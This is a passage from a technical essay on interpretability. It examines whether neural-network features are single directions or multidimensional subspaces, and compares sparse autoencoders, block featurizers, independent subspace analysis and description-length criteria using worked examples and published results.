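Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, consider this the right outcome. They treat a group of mutually exclusive features as the possible values of one variable, such as the previous word in a text. Their method divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces and rotates it so that, within each subspace, every point has a close neighbour. It merges two subspaces if their mutual information, divided by their total dimension,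 exceeds a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tried the method on a small network that had learned to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active on any input. The method correctly separated the groups. Each group occupied only five dimensions, but the method gave each a six-dimensional subspace because the subspaces together have to fill all 12 dimensions. They describe each group as one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because features depend on each other within groups and not between them. But the data was built from 40 single directions, and by the mixture formula each group is reducible, because a positive share of inputs lies on each feature's line. Both descriptions seem accurate to me, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to call a feature.

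Exclusivity is also hard to observe. If a feature is present on 1% of inputs and twelve latents divide it evenly, each latent fires on about one input in 1,200. Two unrelated latents firing at that rate would fire together on only about one input in 1.4 million, so their never firing together in a sample of 100,000 inputs is not evidence that they are exclusive.

A more serious limit of the ISA theorems is that they assume an invertible mixing matrix, so the dimensions of all the parts can add up to no more than d. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, enough for at most 384 planes, but according to the superposition hypothesis, networks exceed such limits.

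For one-dimensional sources, the theory extends to the overcomplete case. If no source is Gaussian, the data are known to determine all the directions as long as no two lie on the same line. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) shows that when one source may be Gaussian, the data still determine directions in general position if there are at most d(d−1)/2 of them, which is about 294,500 for GPT-2 Small. In a plane, three directions are too many. In Wang and Seigal's example, the sources lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and replacing the third direction with (1, 2) and adjusting the sources produces exactly the same data.

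Even when the directions are unique, the amount of each source on a given input isn't uniquely determined, because there are more unknowns than equations. The results also assume that the sources are independent, which the atoms of a tiling are not. They therefore don't cover the case that matters most for SAEs, in which many blocks share too few dimensions and the alternative description is a tiling.

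### Merging features that occur together

A method that looks for blocks can also make the opposite mistake of combining two separate features in one larger block. Suppose features A and B each fill a plane. Each is present on 10% of inputs, and both are present on 5%, five times the rate expected if they were independent. On inputs with at least one of them, two separate blocks give an average of 1.33 active blocks. A merged four-dimensional block gives exactly 1 and reconstructs the activations equally well, so it scores better if descriptions are compared by their number of active blocks.

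Single atoms offer some protection against this. In the proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, only one latent may fire for two perpendicular features. An atom halfway between them reconstructs the pair perfectly if both have the same strength, but it loses half the squared length when only one is present. A merged block loses nothing in either case, because its coordinates can vary independently.

The unweighted group penalty rewards merging too, as it did for the perpendicular features of lengths 3 and 4. With the √b weight, merging never lowers the penalty. If two perpendicular parts have lengths r₁ and r₂ and dimensions b₁ and b₂, then

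√(b₁+b₂) · √(r₁² + r₂²) ≥ √b₁ · r₁ + √b₂ · r₂.

This inequality holds for any perpendicular parts, including the two axes of a genuine circle, so it does not solve over-merging. One penalty favours merging whatever the data are, and the other favours splitting.

The pattern of co-occurrence is more informative. In the example, a third of the inputs with A or B contain A alone. These all lie in A's plane, so v·f is zero on them for a direction v in B's plane. The mixture index of the merged block is therefore at least 33% at any ε. If A and B each occurred alone on only 5% of the inputs with A or B, this lower bound would be 5%, which is too low at ε = 0.1 to distinguish the block from an ordinary circle, whose index is 22%.

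A test of independence gives the wrong answer here. B is more likely when A is present, and this alone gives them 0.09 bits of mutual information, even if their values are unrelated. Exact ISA therefore keeps A and B together as one irreducible part. Whether Huang and Hahn's method would merge them depends on its threshold.

Identifying both features requires some inputs with A but not B and others with B but not A. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes this among the assumptions of its uniqueness proof for ordinary latents. The proof requires that, for every pair of concepts, there are two inputs with no active concepts in common, one containing the first concept and the other the second. If B never occurs without A, the inputs with A alone still determine A's plane. But B's plane can tilt towards A's without changing the reconstruction or the set of active blocks, because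 A's coordinates can compensate.

If A and B always occur together, they can be separated only by their values. Two circles with independent angles are separable, so the definition splits them into two features, one in each plane. The curve orientations that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 trace loops in three planes, but a single angle sets the position in all three. The point in the first plane determines the points in the other two, so the three planes belong to one six-dimensional feature.

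## Can description length decide between a block and a tiling?

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to send the activations at a fixed accuracy, including the bits for the dictionary. We can use it to compare a plane with an overcomplete tiling of that plane, a comparison that the definition of an irreducible feature does not include.

### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants a receiver to be able to rebuild n activations. In a *two-part code*, the sender transmits the dictionary once and then a code for each activation. The sender and receiver must agree beforehand on how much distortion to allow, because an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. The *minimum description length* principle is to prefer the description that takes the fewest bits in total.

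Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs. If an SAE has M latents, s of them are active on an input, and each output needs B bits, then the code for that input takes at most about

s · (B + log₂M) bits.

Each active latent takes log₂M bits to identify, where M is the number of latents in the dictionary, and B bits for its value. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison is a little unfair because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, so they seem to have multiplied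 the two terms instead of adding them. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three.

Description length also rules out the two descriptions that fit every dataset, if it includes the dictionary. With one atom for each of a million activations, naming the right atom takes only 20 bits, but the dictionary takes as many bits as the data. With one block for the whole space, every code has 768 coordinates. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary for large datasets because its length does not grow with n. That holds only for a dictionary of fixed size, and a dictionary with one atom per activation grows with the data.

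Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use "description length" in a different sense, to mean the largest number of atoms active on any input. They prove a uniqueness theorem for it. If a dictionary of M atoms rebuilds every activation exactly with at most K active, any 2K of its atoms are well conditioned (no combination of them nearly cancels), and the inputs thoroughly cover every combination of K atoms, then no other well-conditioned dictionary is exact with fewer than K active atoms, and a dictionary with fewer than M atoms must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem does not apply to a circle centred on the origin, because coding the circle exactly with non-negative coefficients takes at least three atoms in the plane, and three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so they cannot be well conditioned.

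### A circle takes five bits either way

To describe points on the unit circle with a squared error of at most 1%, the tiling needs 32 one-sided atoms, so naming the active one takes log₂32 = 5 bits. If the feature always has length one, we don't need to send the atom's output.

The block has two coordinates, but on a circle they depend on a single angle. Rounding that angle to one of 32 equally spaced values also takes 5 bits, and the receiver rebuilds the same 32 points from either description.

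Ignoring the circle and sending the two coordinates separately would take more bits, about 7 for the same average error. Encoding long runs of points jointly would take slightly fewer, with a minimum of about 4.75. *Do Neural Networks Compress Manifolds Optimally?* (2022) shows that when points are sent one at a time, the shortest code cuts the circle into arcs and sends the arc that contains the point, so the best code of this kind for the block's coordinates is a tiling.

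The same is true in any number of dimensions. A code that uses N different messages for the block's coordinates can rebuild at most N different points. A dictionary with those points as atoms can rebuild them too, and naming an atom takes exactly as many bits as sending the message. If the feature varies in strength, either code must also include the strength.

Dytso and Cardone (2024), in *Uniform Distribution on (n-1)-Sphere*, give the minimum number of bits needed to describe a point drawn uniformly from a sphere in b dimensions. If D is the average squared error as a fraction of the squared radius, this minimum grows as ((b−1)/2) · log₂(1/D) when D is small. The number of atoms in a tiling grows as (1/D)^((b−1)/2), and its base-2 logarithm is the same expression. Halving the length of the error therefore takes b−1 extra bits in either description, so only the dictionary can make one description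 shorter than the other.

### What the dictionary adds

Specifying a unit vector in d dimensions takes d−1 numbers, and specifying a b-dimensional subspace takes b(d−b), because rotating the basis vectors within the subspace doesn't change it. For d = 768, the 32 atoms take 32 × 767 = 24,544 numbers and the plane takes 2 × 766 = 1,532.

A common convention charges ½log₂n bits for each number. The reasoning is that n observations determine a number to an accuracy of about 1/√n, so more digits would be wasted. This gives the following costs per occurrence of the feature:

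| Description | Numbers in the dictionary | Bits for the code | Bits for the dictionary, 10,000 occurrences | Bits for the dictionary, 1 million occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1,532 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.015 |
| Four one-sided basis atoms | 3,068 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.031 |
| 32 atoms around the circle | 24,544 | 5 | 16.3 | 0.245 |

With 10,000 occurrences, the plane saves 15 bits per occurrence, three times the length of the code. With a million, it saves 0.23 bits. Interpretability researchers often have more data than that. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, so a feature present on 1% of them would occur 80 million times, and the saving would be 0.004 bits per occurrence. Any small inefficiency in how the sender encodes the angle would outweigh it.

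(The four basis atoms reach 5 bits only if the sender encodes their two outputs jointly. They then do almost as well as the block, so description length gives little reason to prefer a block to an SAE that has captured the plane.)

The convention probably exaggerates the saving for large n. At a fixed distortion, atoms don't need to be far more precise than the allowed error. Sending each atom to within 1% of its length takes about 6.6 bits per number for any n, and the plane's saving at a million occurrences then falls to 0.15 bits.

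A more basic objection is that these figures are calculated as if the 32 atoms were unrelated. A sender who notices that they all lie in one plane can send the plane and one angle per atom, which takes 1,564 numbers. The tiling then needs only 0.0003 bits more than the block at a million occurrences. But this sender has used the plane to compress the dictionary, so the description lengths support the claim that the atoms share a plane. They provide almost no evidence about whether the feature is a point with free coordinates or a choice among 32 directions.

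The result is much clearer in higher dimensions. If only one atom is active at a time, representing a feature that fills a sphere in six dimensions with an error of 10% takes at least 580,000 one-sided atoms. With a million occurrences, each atom would be used fewer than two times on average, and the dictionary would take more than 4,400 bits per occurrence, compared with 0.05 for the block. Description length therefore clearly rules out the tiling by single atoms, but it does not rule out a basis of 12 one-sided atoms with up to six active.

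The training objective can also include a penalty for atoms. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds each atom's largest output over the whole dataset to the usual squared error and L1 penalty, and interprets the three terms as the description lengths of the residual, the codes and the dictionary. On the unit circle, the new term is about 32 for the tiling and 4 for the one-sided basis, whatever the number of inputs. Like a dictionary's actual description length, it matters less as the dataset grows. But it measures output size, not bits, so we again have to choose its weight relative to the other terms.

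### Seven weekdays

If a feature takes only seven equally common values, at fixed points evenly spaced around a circle, identifying the value takes log₂7 = 2.81 bits per occurrence. Describing the seven atoms takes 5,369 numbers. A block that still rounds its angle to 32 equally likely values spends 5 bits per occurrence, because its code covers all 32 angles even though most never occur. A third option is to send the plane and a list of the seven angles, then a position in the list for each occurrence.

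| Description | Total bits per occurrence, 10,000 occurrences | Total bits per occurrence, 1 million occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Plane, angle rounded to 32 values | 6.02 | 5.02 |
| Seven atoms | 6.37 | 2.86 |
| Plane with a list of seven angles | 3.83 | 2.82 |

Of the first two descriptions, the block description is shorter at 10,000 occurrences and the atom description is shorter at a million, with the change at about 12,000. Choosing between them for the weekdays would therefore depend on how much text the researcher had collected. The third description is shorter than both, and it combines the block's subspace with the atoms' short list of values.

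Whether this third description counts as a block is partly a matter of definition. If the sender encoded a block's coordinates according to how often they occur, the code would pick out the seven values automatically and need about 2.81 bits. The fewer dimensions the seven directions span, the more numbers a block with a list saves in the dictionary. It saves 3,830 when they span a plane, but would save only 762 if they spanned six dimensions.

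### Sending each latent separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the codes that the sender can use. They argue that an explanation is useful only if people can understand each latent without knowing the state of the others, a property they call *independent additivity*. The description length of a code is then the sum of the description lengths of its latents. A latent that is either on or off, and on with probability p, has a description length equal to its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

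Because of this restriction, description length and sparsity can favor different SAEs. In the paper's example, two on-off features A and B have directions v_A and v_B. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or it can have three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for A and B together, with the atom v_A + v_B. Both versions rebuild the same activations. The split version always has fewer active latents on average, because it uses one latent instead of two when A and B are both on.

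Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. Describing them with two latents takes 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input. Splitting them into three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, takes 0.954 bits if A and B are independent and so occur together on 1% of inputs. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, the three latents need only 0.859 bits. Splitting becomes better when they occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs. This rule is sensible because it adds a latent for the combination only when the combination is much more common than chance.

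But the rule comes from requiring the sender to encode each latent separately, not from the data. If the sender could encode the latents jointly, both versions would have four possible outcomes with the same probabilities and would take the same number of bits (0.848 in the second case). Someone who doubts that latents have to be understandable one at a time has no reason to accept the boundary.

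For the circle, even requiring the latents to be coded separately barely helps to decide between a block and a tiling. If the feature is present on 1% of inputs, coding 32 latents separately takes 32 · H(0.01/32) = 0.1309 bits per input. One block takes H(0.01) bits to encode whether the feature is present and 5 more when it is, for an average of 0.1308 bits per input. The block has a noticeable advantage only if the feature is present most of the time. If it is always present, the 32 latents take 6.4 bits and the block takes 5.

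The simpler bound s(B + log₂M) favours the tiling. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents with 7 bits per value, a single active atom takes 21.6 bits and two basis atoms take 43.2. The bound counts two indices and two full values, even though the first atom makes the second easy to predict. Ranking SAEs by this bound would therefore reintroduce the sparsity penalty's bias towards the tiling.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also used description length to choose an SAE for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels to the same test error, rounded the outputs to about five bits, and added up the entropies of the latents. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide, sparse ones learned near-copies of whole digits. The SAE with the shortest codes learned longer strokes that several digits share. This was an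 early sign that description length can have a minimum between the two extremes on real data. However, the total left out the decoder, which matters for a dataset as small as MNIST. With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels and ½log₂n bits per decoder weight, each extra atom would add about 0.1 bits per image, so a thousand atoms would add about 100.

### Older criteria for the number and dimension of subspaces

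Researchers in computer vision faced a similar problem two decades earlier. They had points from an unknown number of subspaces of unknown dimensions, for example the motions of several objects in a video, and any such dataset fits one large subspace or many lines. Huang, Ma and Vidal (2004), in *Minimum Effective Dimension for Mixtures of Subspaces*, proposed choosing the description that needs the fewest real numbers per point within a given error tolerance. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of Subspace Arrangements with Applications in Modeling and Segmenting Mixed Data*, write this *effective dimension* as

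(1/n) · Σ [b_g(d − b_g) + n_g b_g],

where subspace g has dimension b_g and contains n_g of the n points. The first term counts the numbers that specify the subspace, and the second counts the coordinates of its points.

In one example, 30 points lie on a plane in three dimensions and 15 lie on each of two lines. Two planes fit all the points, since one plane can contain both lines, but their effective dimension is 2.07, compared with 1.6 for the correct description of one plane and two lines. One subspace that fills the whole space and one line per point are both useless descriptions, and both have an effective dimension of exactly d, the dimension of the space.

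Description length gives a strange answer for the circle. A plane needs two coordinates per point, while a line needs one, and 16 lines through the origin keep the largest squared error below 1%. Over n occurrences of the feature, the plane takes 2 + 1,532/n numbers per point and the lines take 1 + 12,272/n, so the lines give the shorter description once n exceeds about 10,700. But the effective dimension counts only real numbers, so it leaves out the choice among the 16 lines. Including the four bits needed for that choice would remove most of the advantage.

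Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, do charge for the name. They treat each group of points as roughly Gaussian. With n points as the columns of a matrix V and a mean squared error of ε², the cost of a group is

((n + d)/2) · log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) · VVᵀ) bits.

The part proportional to n counts the bits for the points, and the part proportional to d counts the bits for the group's main axes, so the formula includes the length of a kind of dictionary. For a group with n_g of the n points, it takes another n_g log₂(n/n_g) bits to record which points belong to it. The algorithm starts with every point as its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that saves the most bits, until no merge helps. In simulations with 100 points per dimension and some noise, it found subspaces of dimensions 6, 3 and 1 in a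 seven-dimensional space without being given their number or size, and put 99.8% of the points in the right group. A standard method for fitting mixtures put 66% in the right group.

They also work through the case closest to ours, in which two groups span the same subspace and have the same covariance. Splitting them saves no bits on the coordinates and adds the bits needed to name the group, so the shorter description keeps them together. This is a good argument against splitting a Gaussian feature, but it does not apply to a circle. Within the plane, at a mean squared error of 1%, the formula gives about 6.7 bits per point for the whole circle. If each group may have its own mean, eight separate arcs take about 4.8 bits per point once there is enough data to neglect the bits for the means. The arcs need fewer bits because they avoid covering the empty middle of the circle, as the single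 Gaussian code does. If every group must be centred on the origin, treating the whole plane as one group again gives the shorter description. The outcome therefore depends on the family of codes, even when the data, the distortion and the treatment of names are the same.

Neither criterion transfers directly to a network's activations, because both assume that each point lies in one subspace, while an activation is usually a sum of points from several subspaces.

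### Blocks and single directions in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues adapted description length to such sums and used it to compare block sizes on the final layer of DINOv3. Fel and colleagues add four terms for each activation, with G blocks of dimension b and s of them active:

- The support, log₂(G choose s), says which blocks are active.
- The code takes ½log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits for each coordinate of an active block, where σ² is the variance of that coordinate when the block is active and δ is the distortion per coordinate.
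- The residual, which is whatever the blocks fail to rebuild, takes ½log₂(1 + λ/δ) bits for each of its principal directions, where λ is the variance along that direction.
- The dictionary takes Gb(d−b) numbers at ½log₂n bits each, divided by the n activations.

Because the sender also pays for the residual, the formula can compare featurizers with different reconstruction errors at one common distortion.

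To choose the distortion, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and fed them to linear classifiers trained on the unrounded activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until rounding had removed about 20% of the variance explained. Depth estimation was more sensitive and needed about 90% of the variance explained to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore focused on the description lengths at distortions of 20% and 10%. Basing the distortion on task performance is better than picking an arbitrary number, but rounding spreads its error over all coordinates, while a featurizer can lose a rare feature completely. An error of 20% may therefore be harmless when it comes from rounding but harmful when it comes from a featurizer.

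Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers, 96 for each of three ways of building a block autoencoder. They varied the block dimension b from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. For the variant with perpendicular directions inside each block, the b that gave the shortest description was between 2 and 4, and it fell as the number of blocks grew. For the variant with an unconstrained encoder and decoder, the best b was between 1 and 3, so in some settings single directions were at least as good as blocks. The third variant, which uses a group lasso penalty, tolerated larger blocks but left a residual that took more bits to encode. They warn that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and they trust only the general direction of the effect.

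### What the comparison with b = 1 leaves out

They attribute the advantage of blocks to the support term. An SAE code must specify all sb active atoms out of Gb, while a block code specifies only the s active blocks. For example, identifying 32 active planes out of 8,192 takes 298 bits, while identifying 64 active atoms out of 16,384 takes 600.

The support argument compares a block with capture, not with a tiling, which has one active atom per feature. If 32 atoms tile each of the 8,192 planes, specifying which 32 of the SAE's 262,144 atoms are active takes 458 bits. That is 160 bits more than for the blocks, or 5 bits per active feature, but the blocks need those 5 bits to encode each feature's angle. The support argument therefore gives blocks no advantage over a tiling of circles.

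Even when a block is compared with capture, the argument depends on an inefficient code. The expression log₂(Gb choose sb) treats every set of atoms as equally likely. If two atoms always fire together, a sender who knows this can name them as a pair, using no more bits than for a block. An SAE that had captured its features perfectly would then take no more bits to describe than the blocks, and the saving would again reflect a regularity that a better code could exploit in either description.

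Fel and colleagues trained featurizers with b = 1, so their measured results do not rely on this argument. But they state the result for the same G and s, where a block dictionary has b times as many atoms and b times as many active numbers. With G = 8,192 and s = 32, the dictionary with b = 3 has 24,576 directions and 96 active coordinates, against 8,192 and 32 for the SAE. That difference alone will leave the SAE with a larger residual. A fairer comparison would be between blocks with b = 2, G = 8,192 and s = 32 and single directions with G = 16,384 and s = 64, both of which are on the grid. When the number of directions is equal, the two dictionaries have almost the same description length, because a direction takes 766 numbers to describe in a plane and 767 alone.

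It is also unclear how well the SAEs could have tiled multidimensional features. At a squared error of 20%, a circle needs four atoms if their outputs can be negative, as they can here, and a sphere in three dimensions needs at least ten. The widest SAE, with 32,768 atoms, could therefore tile 8,192 circles to that accuracy, but fewer than 4,096 such spheres. If DINOv3 has thousands of features of three or more dimensions, the grid did not include the tiling that blocks should be compared with.

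The formula is biased against blocks because its code term treats a block's coordinates as Gaussian. At the precision of our 32-atom example, it assigns 8.3 bits to a circle when 5 would be enough. An atom in a tiling has nearly the same output whenever it is active, so its code term is close to zero and the tiling needs only the 5 bits that identify the atom. Blocks that still have the shorter description probably do describe something real about DINOv3. I take the experiment as fair evidence that DINOv3's activations vary in several directions at once within a typical feature, but not as evidence about whether a sufficiently fine tiling would need more bits than blocks.

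### How many dimensions does a block use?

The best b is a single value for the whole dictionary, so Fel and colleagues also measured how many of its b dimensions each block uses. The *stable rank* is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 if the block uses a single direction and b if it uses all directions equally. As they raised b to 16, the average stable rank levelled off near 3. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun report the average over 32,000 concepts and conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, but add that they "would not call this a final answer".

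The number of dimensions a block appears to use depends heavily on the measure. Another measure, the *effective rank*, is the exponential of the entropy of the variances and gives more weight to weak directions. For two of the three variants, the effective rank at b = 16 was still around ten, about two thirds of the available dimensions. For the group lasso variant it was under three, probably because the penalty concentrates each block on a few directions.

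The curve feature in InceptionV1 takes up at least six dimensions, but its stable rank can be much lower. If the loop's variance is split evenly between the two directions of its strongest plane, each holds about 29.5% of the total, so the stable rank is about 3.4. A stable rank of 3 could therefore come from a three-dimensional feature with equal variances or from a much larger subspace with a few dominant directions. How many of the weaker directions to keep depends on the distortion δ, because the formula adds almost no description length for a direction whose variance is far below δ and would leave it to the residual.

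## Does feature splitting in sparse autoencoders hide subspaces?

If many features vary in several directions, an SAE with one-dimensional atoms has to divide each feature among several latents. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this was why larger SAEs replace one latent with several finer ones. But latents also split for reasons unrelated to multidimensional features, and the reason is rarely obvious from a list of fine-grained latents.

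### What a split looks like

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with two latents for words beginning with L, where one might expect a single latent. One fires on the lower-case letter and the other on the capital. To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the output of one latent, then two, and so on, and recorded a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active latents.

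A group of fine latents can have at least four causes. The latents may tile a subspace. The network may have separate directions for narrower concepts, such as algebra and geometry within mathematics, which only a larger dictionary has room for. A specific latent may absorb a general one, so that the general latent stays off when the specific one fires. Or a latent may stand for a combination of concepts. For example, Chanin and colleagues cite Bart Bussmann and others, who trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

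In idealized form, each cause predicts something different:

| Cause | Directions of the atoms | Which latents fire together | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled subspace | all within b dimensions, neighbours close | one, or a few neighbours | more atoms in the same b dimensions |
| Finer concepts | a shared direction plus a new one for each concept | one, if the concepts exclude each other | new dimensions until the concepts run out |
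| Absorption | the specific atom contains part of the general direction | the specific latent without the general one | more specific latents, more gaps in the general one |
| Combinations | sums of the parts' directions | the combined latent without its parts | more combinations, no new dimensions |

Co-activation alone is a poor guide to the cause, because all four causes can produce latents that fire one at a time. The latents' directions are more informative, because tiling and combinations put many atoms into a few dimensions, while finer concepts keep adding dimensions. For example, three on-off concepts have seven combinations with at least one concept on, and the seven corresponding atoms span only three dimensions. We can tell such a group from a tiled three-dimensional feature by checking whether its parts are statistically independent.

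Feature splitting can correctly list narrower concepts and still hide a subspace, because a network can arrange those concepts within a few dimensions. Language models do this with the days of the week.

### Absorption needs only single directions

Absorption can occur even when every feature is one-dimensional. Chanin and colleagues built synthetic activations from four perpendicular directions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the data was changed so that the second feature occurred only with the first, the second latent's atom became the sum of both directions, and the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The reconstruction is exact with or without absorption, but when both features are present, absorption uses one active latent instead of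 two and has a lower L1 penalty.

This also happens in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stays off for the word "short", and a latent specific to that word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues compared the "short" latent's atom with a *probe*, a linear classifier trained to detect the first letter. Their cosine was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe direction. Turning it off sharply reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter. After they removed the probe direction from its atom, turning the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

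They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on two other language models. Absorption increased with dictionary size and with sparsity. Tiling should increase under the same conditions, so finding more splitting in larger dictionaries does not favour the subspace explanation over absorption. Here absorption hides a single direction, which is spread across the main latent and the latents that cover its exceptions.

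### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama

In the broadest test of the subspace explanation, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which divides its dictionary into nested groups of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance, the cutoff for their main analysis.

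The features are nine concepts that should vary smoothly or have some other known structure, including temperature, age, colour, year and day of the week. Most of the datasets consist of a template filled with different values, for example "They are 47 years old." The age dataset has 99 prompts, and the weekday dataset has 420, which combine days with times.

They then asked how many atoms it takes to rebuild each manifold:

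1. Pick the atom whose direction explains the most variance on the manifold.
2. Remove the part of the activations along that atom and pick the atom that explains the most of what is left.
3. After n picks, keep the SAE's own outputs for those n latents, set the rest to zero, and measure how much of the variance the reconstruction explains.

If an SAE had captured a manifold, the score should have stopped rising once n reached the dimension of the manifold's subspace. Averaged over manifolds and types of SAE, it instead levelled off "well beyond" that dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds, which agrees with their synthetic results at generous budgets.

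This is good evidence that the SAEs don't use the smallest possible group of atoms. It is weaker evidence about any particular feature, because an average can mix captured manifolds with diluted ones. A feature centred on its mean also needs up to 2b one-sided atoms, so even a perfect basis should show some delay beyond b. Changing 47 to 48 in a prompt changes the digits as well as the age. Some of the extra latents may describe the digits, which would make them separate features rather than fragments of the age manifold.

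Bhalla and colleagues plotted the outputs of the ten most relevant latents against the year and found smooth, overlapping bumps, much like the tuning curves of neurons in the brain. But in most of the SAEs, some latents fire every ten years, on the last digit, while others carry information about the decade. Ten digit latents and about twenty decade latents would be enough to identify each of the 199 years in the set, with two latents active at a time. Across these prompts, the last digit gives almost no information about the decade, so if the two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, the year would be a separable feature under Engels and colleagues' definition. In that case the SAE has correctly found two parts, although it may still have tiled each of them.

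In the map of the most active latents around the weekdays, the regions corresponded to individual days. The same pattern would appear whether the latents tiled a circle or represented seven separate concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs. The atoms' directions agreed only weakly between SAEs, and outputs on random text did not clearly align. On the points of a single manifold, however, the outputs aligned strongly. They infer that the SAEs share the geometry but not the individual latents. This is consistent with a shared subspace, although for weekdays the same agreement would appear if every SAE had latents for the same seven days.

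### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

In InceptionV1 we can compare how neurons, SAE latents and a block represent the same feature. The neurons leave gaps between the ranges of orientation they respond to, and the SAE latents fill most of these gaps. The 16-dimensional block that Fel and colleagues trained stays active at every orientation, so they regard the many latents as an artifact of the SAE.

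The block's first three *harmonics* are the parts of its output that go round once, twice and three times as the curve turns. Since a sum of harmonics can describe any periodic signal, including noise, Fel and colleagues checked whether the second and third were real. They kept the part of the block's input that goes round once, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same trained block.

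| Share of variance in harmonic | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Output with noise in place of the higher harmonics | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The noise produced almost no signal in the second and third harmonics, so the block did not create these harmonics. The network's raw response contains more of them than the block's output does.

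This test can show whether the harmonics come from the network, but not whether the network represents orientation as one smooth curve or with a row of separate detectors, because neurons with limited ranges also produce higher harmonics. Suppose each neuron has the same bell-shaped tuning curve (a von Mises curve, the circular version of a Gaussian, with concentration 8), 48 degrees wide at half its height and centred on its own preferred orientation. The first four harmonics of the neurons' joint response then hold 45, 30, 16 and 6 percent of the variance, however many neurons there are. The raw response in the table is close to this, so the harmonics are about what one would expect if the network itself tiles orientation with separate detectors. In that case, the SAE did not introduce the tiling.

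Even so, this is probably the clearest case of a split that hides a subspace. The SAE latents cover orientations that the neurons leave out, which suggests that the latents divide a continuous range rather than just copying the neurons. A single modest-sized block holds the whole range.

### Clustering atoms by direction

Finding hidden subspaces without knowing the concept in advance requires a way to decide which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues group atoms that point in similar directions:

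1. Calculate the cosine between every pair of atoms.
2. Divide the atoms into clusters. For about 25,000 GPT-2 latents they used spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network of similarities, and asked for 1,000 clusters. For the 65,536 latents of a Mistral-7B SAE they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and took each connected group as a cluster.
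3. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one cluster, ignoring inputs on which none of them fires.
4. Find the principal components of these reconstructions, the directions along which they vary most, and project the points onto planes formed by successive pairs of components.
5. Calculate the separability and mixture indices in each plane, average them, and use the averages to rank the clusters.

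Linking neighbouring atoms can find a tiled circle because the links form a chain. With seven or more evenly spaced atoms, each is close enough to its neighbours to link to them, so the chain connects even atoms on opposite sides, which have a cosine of −1. The four basis atoms of a captured circle have cosines of 0 or −1, so no links form and the method misses the plane.

Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents on synthetic data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, with only one circle present on each input. Spectral clustering separated the latents for the two planes exactly, and the reconstructions from each cluster recovered the circles almost perfectly.

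In GPT-2, visual inspection of about 500 of the 1,000 clusters turned up three circles: days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the method gave about 2,700 clusters. Inspection of roughly 2,000 of them turned up the days and months again but no other interpretable feature that was clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also included some extra values in sensible places, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

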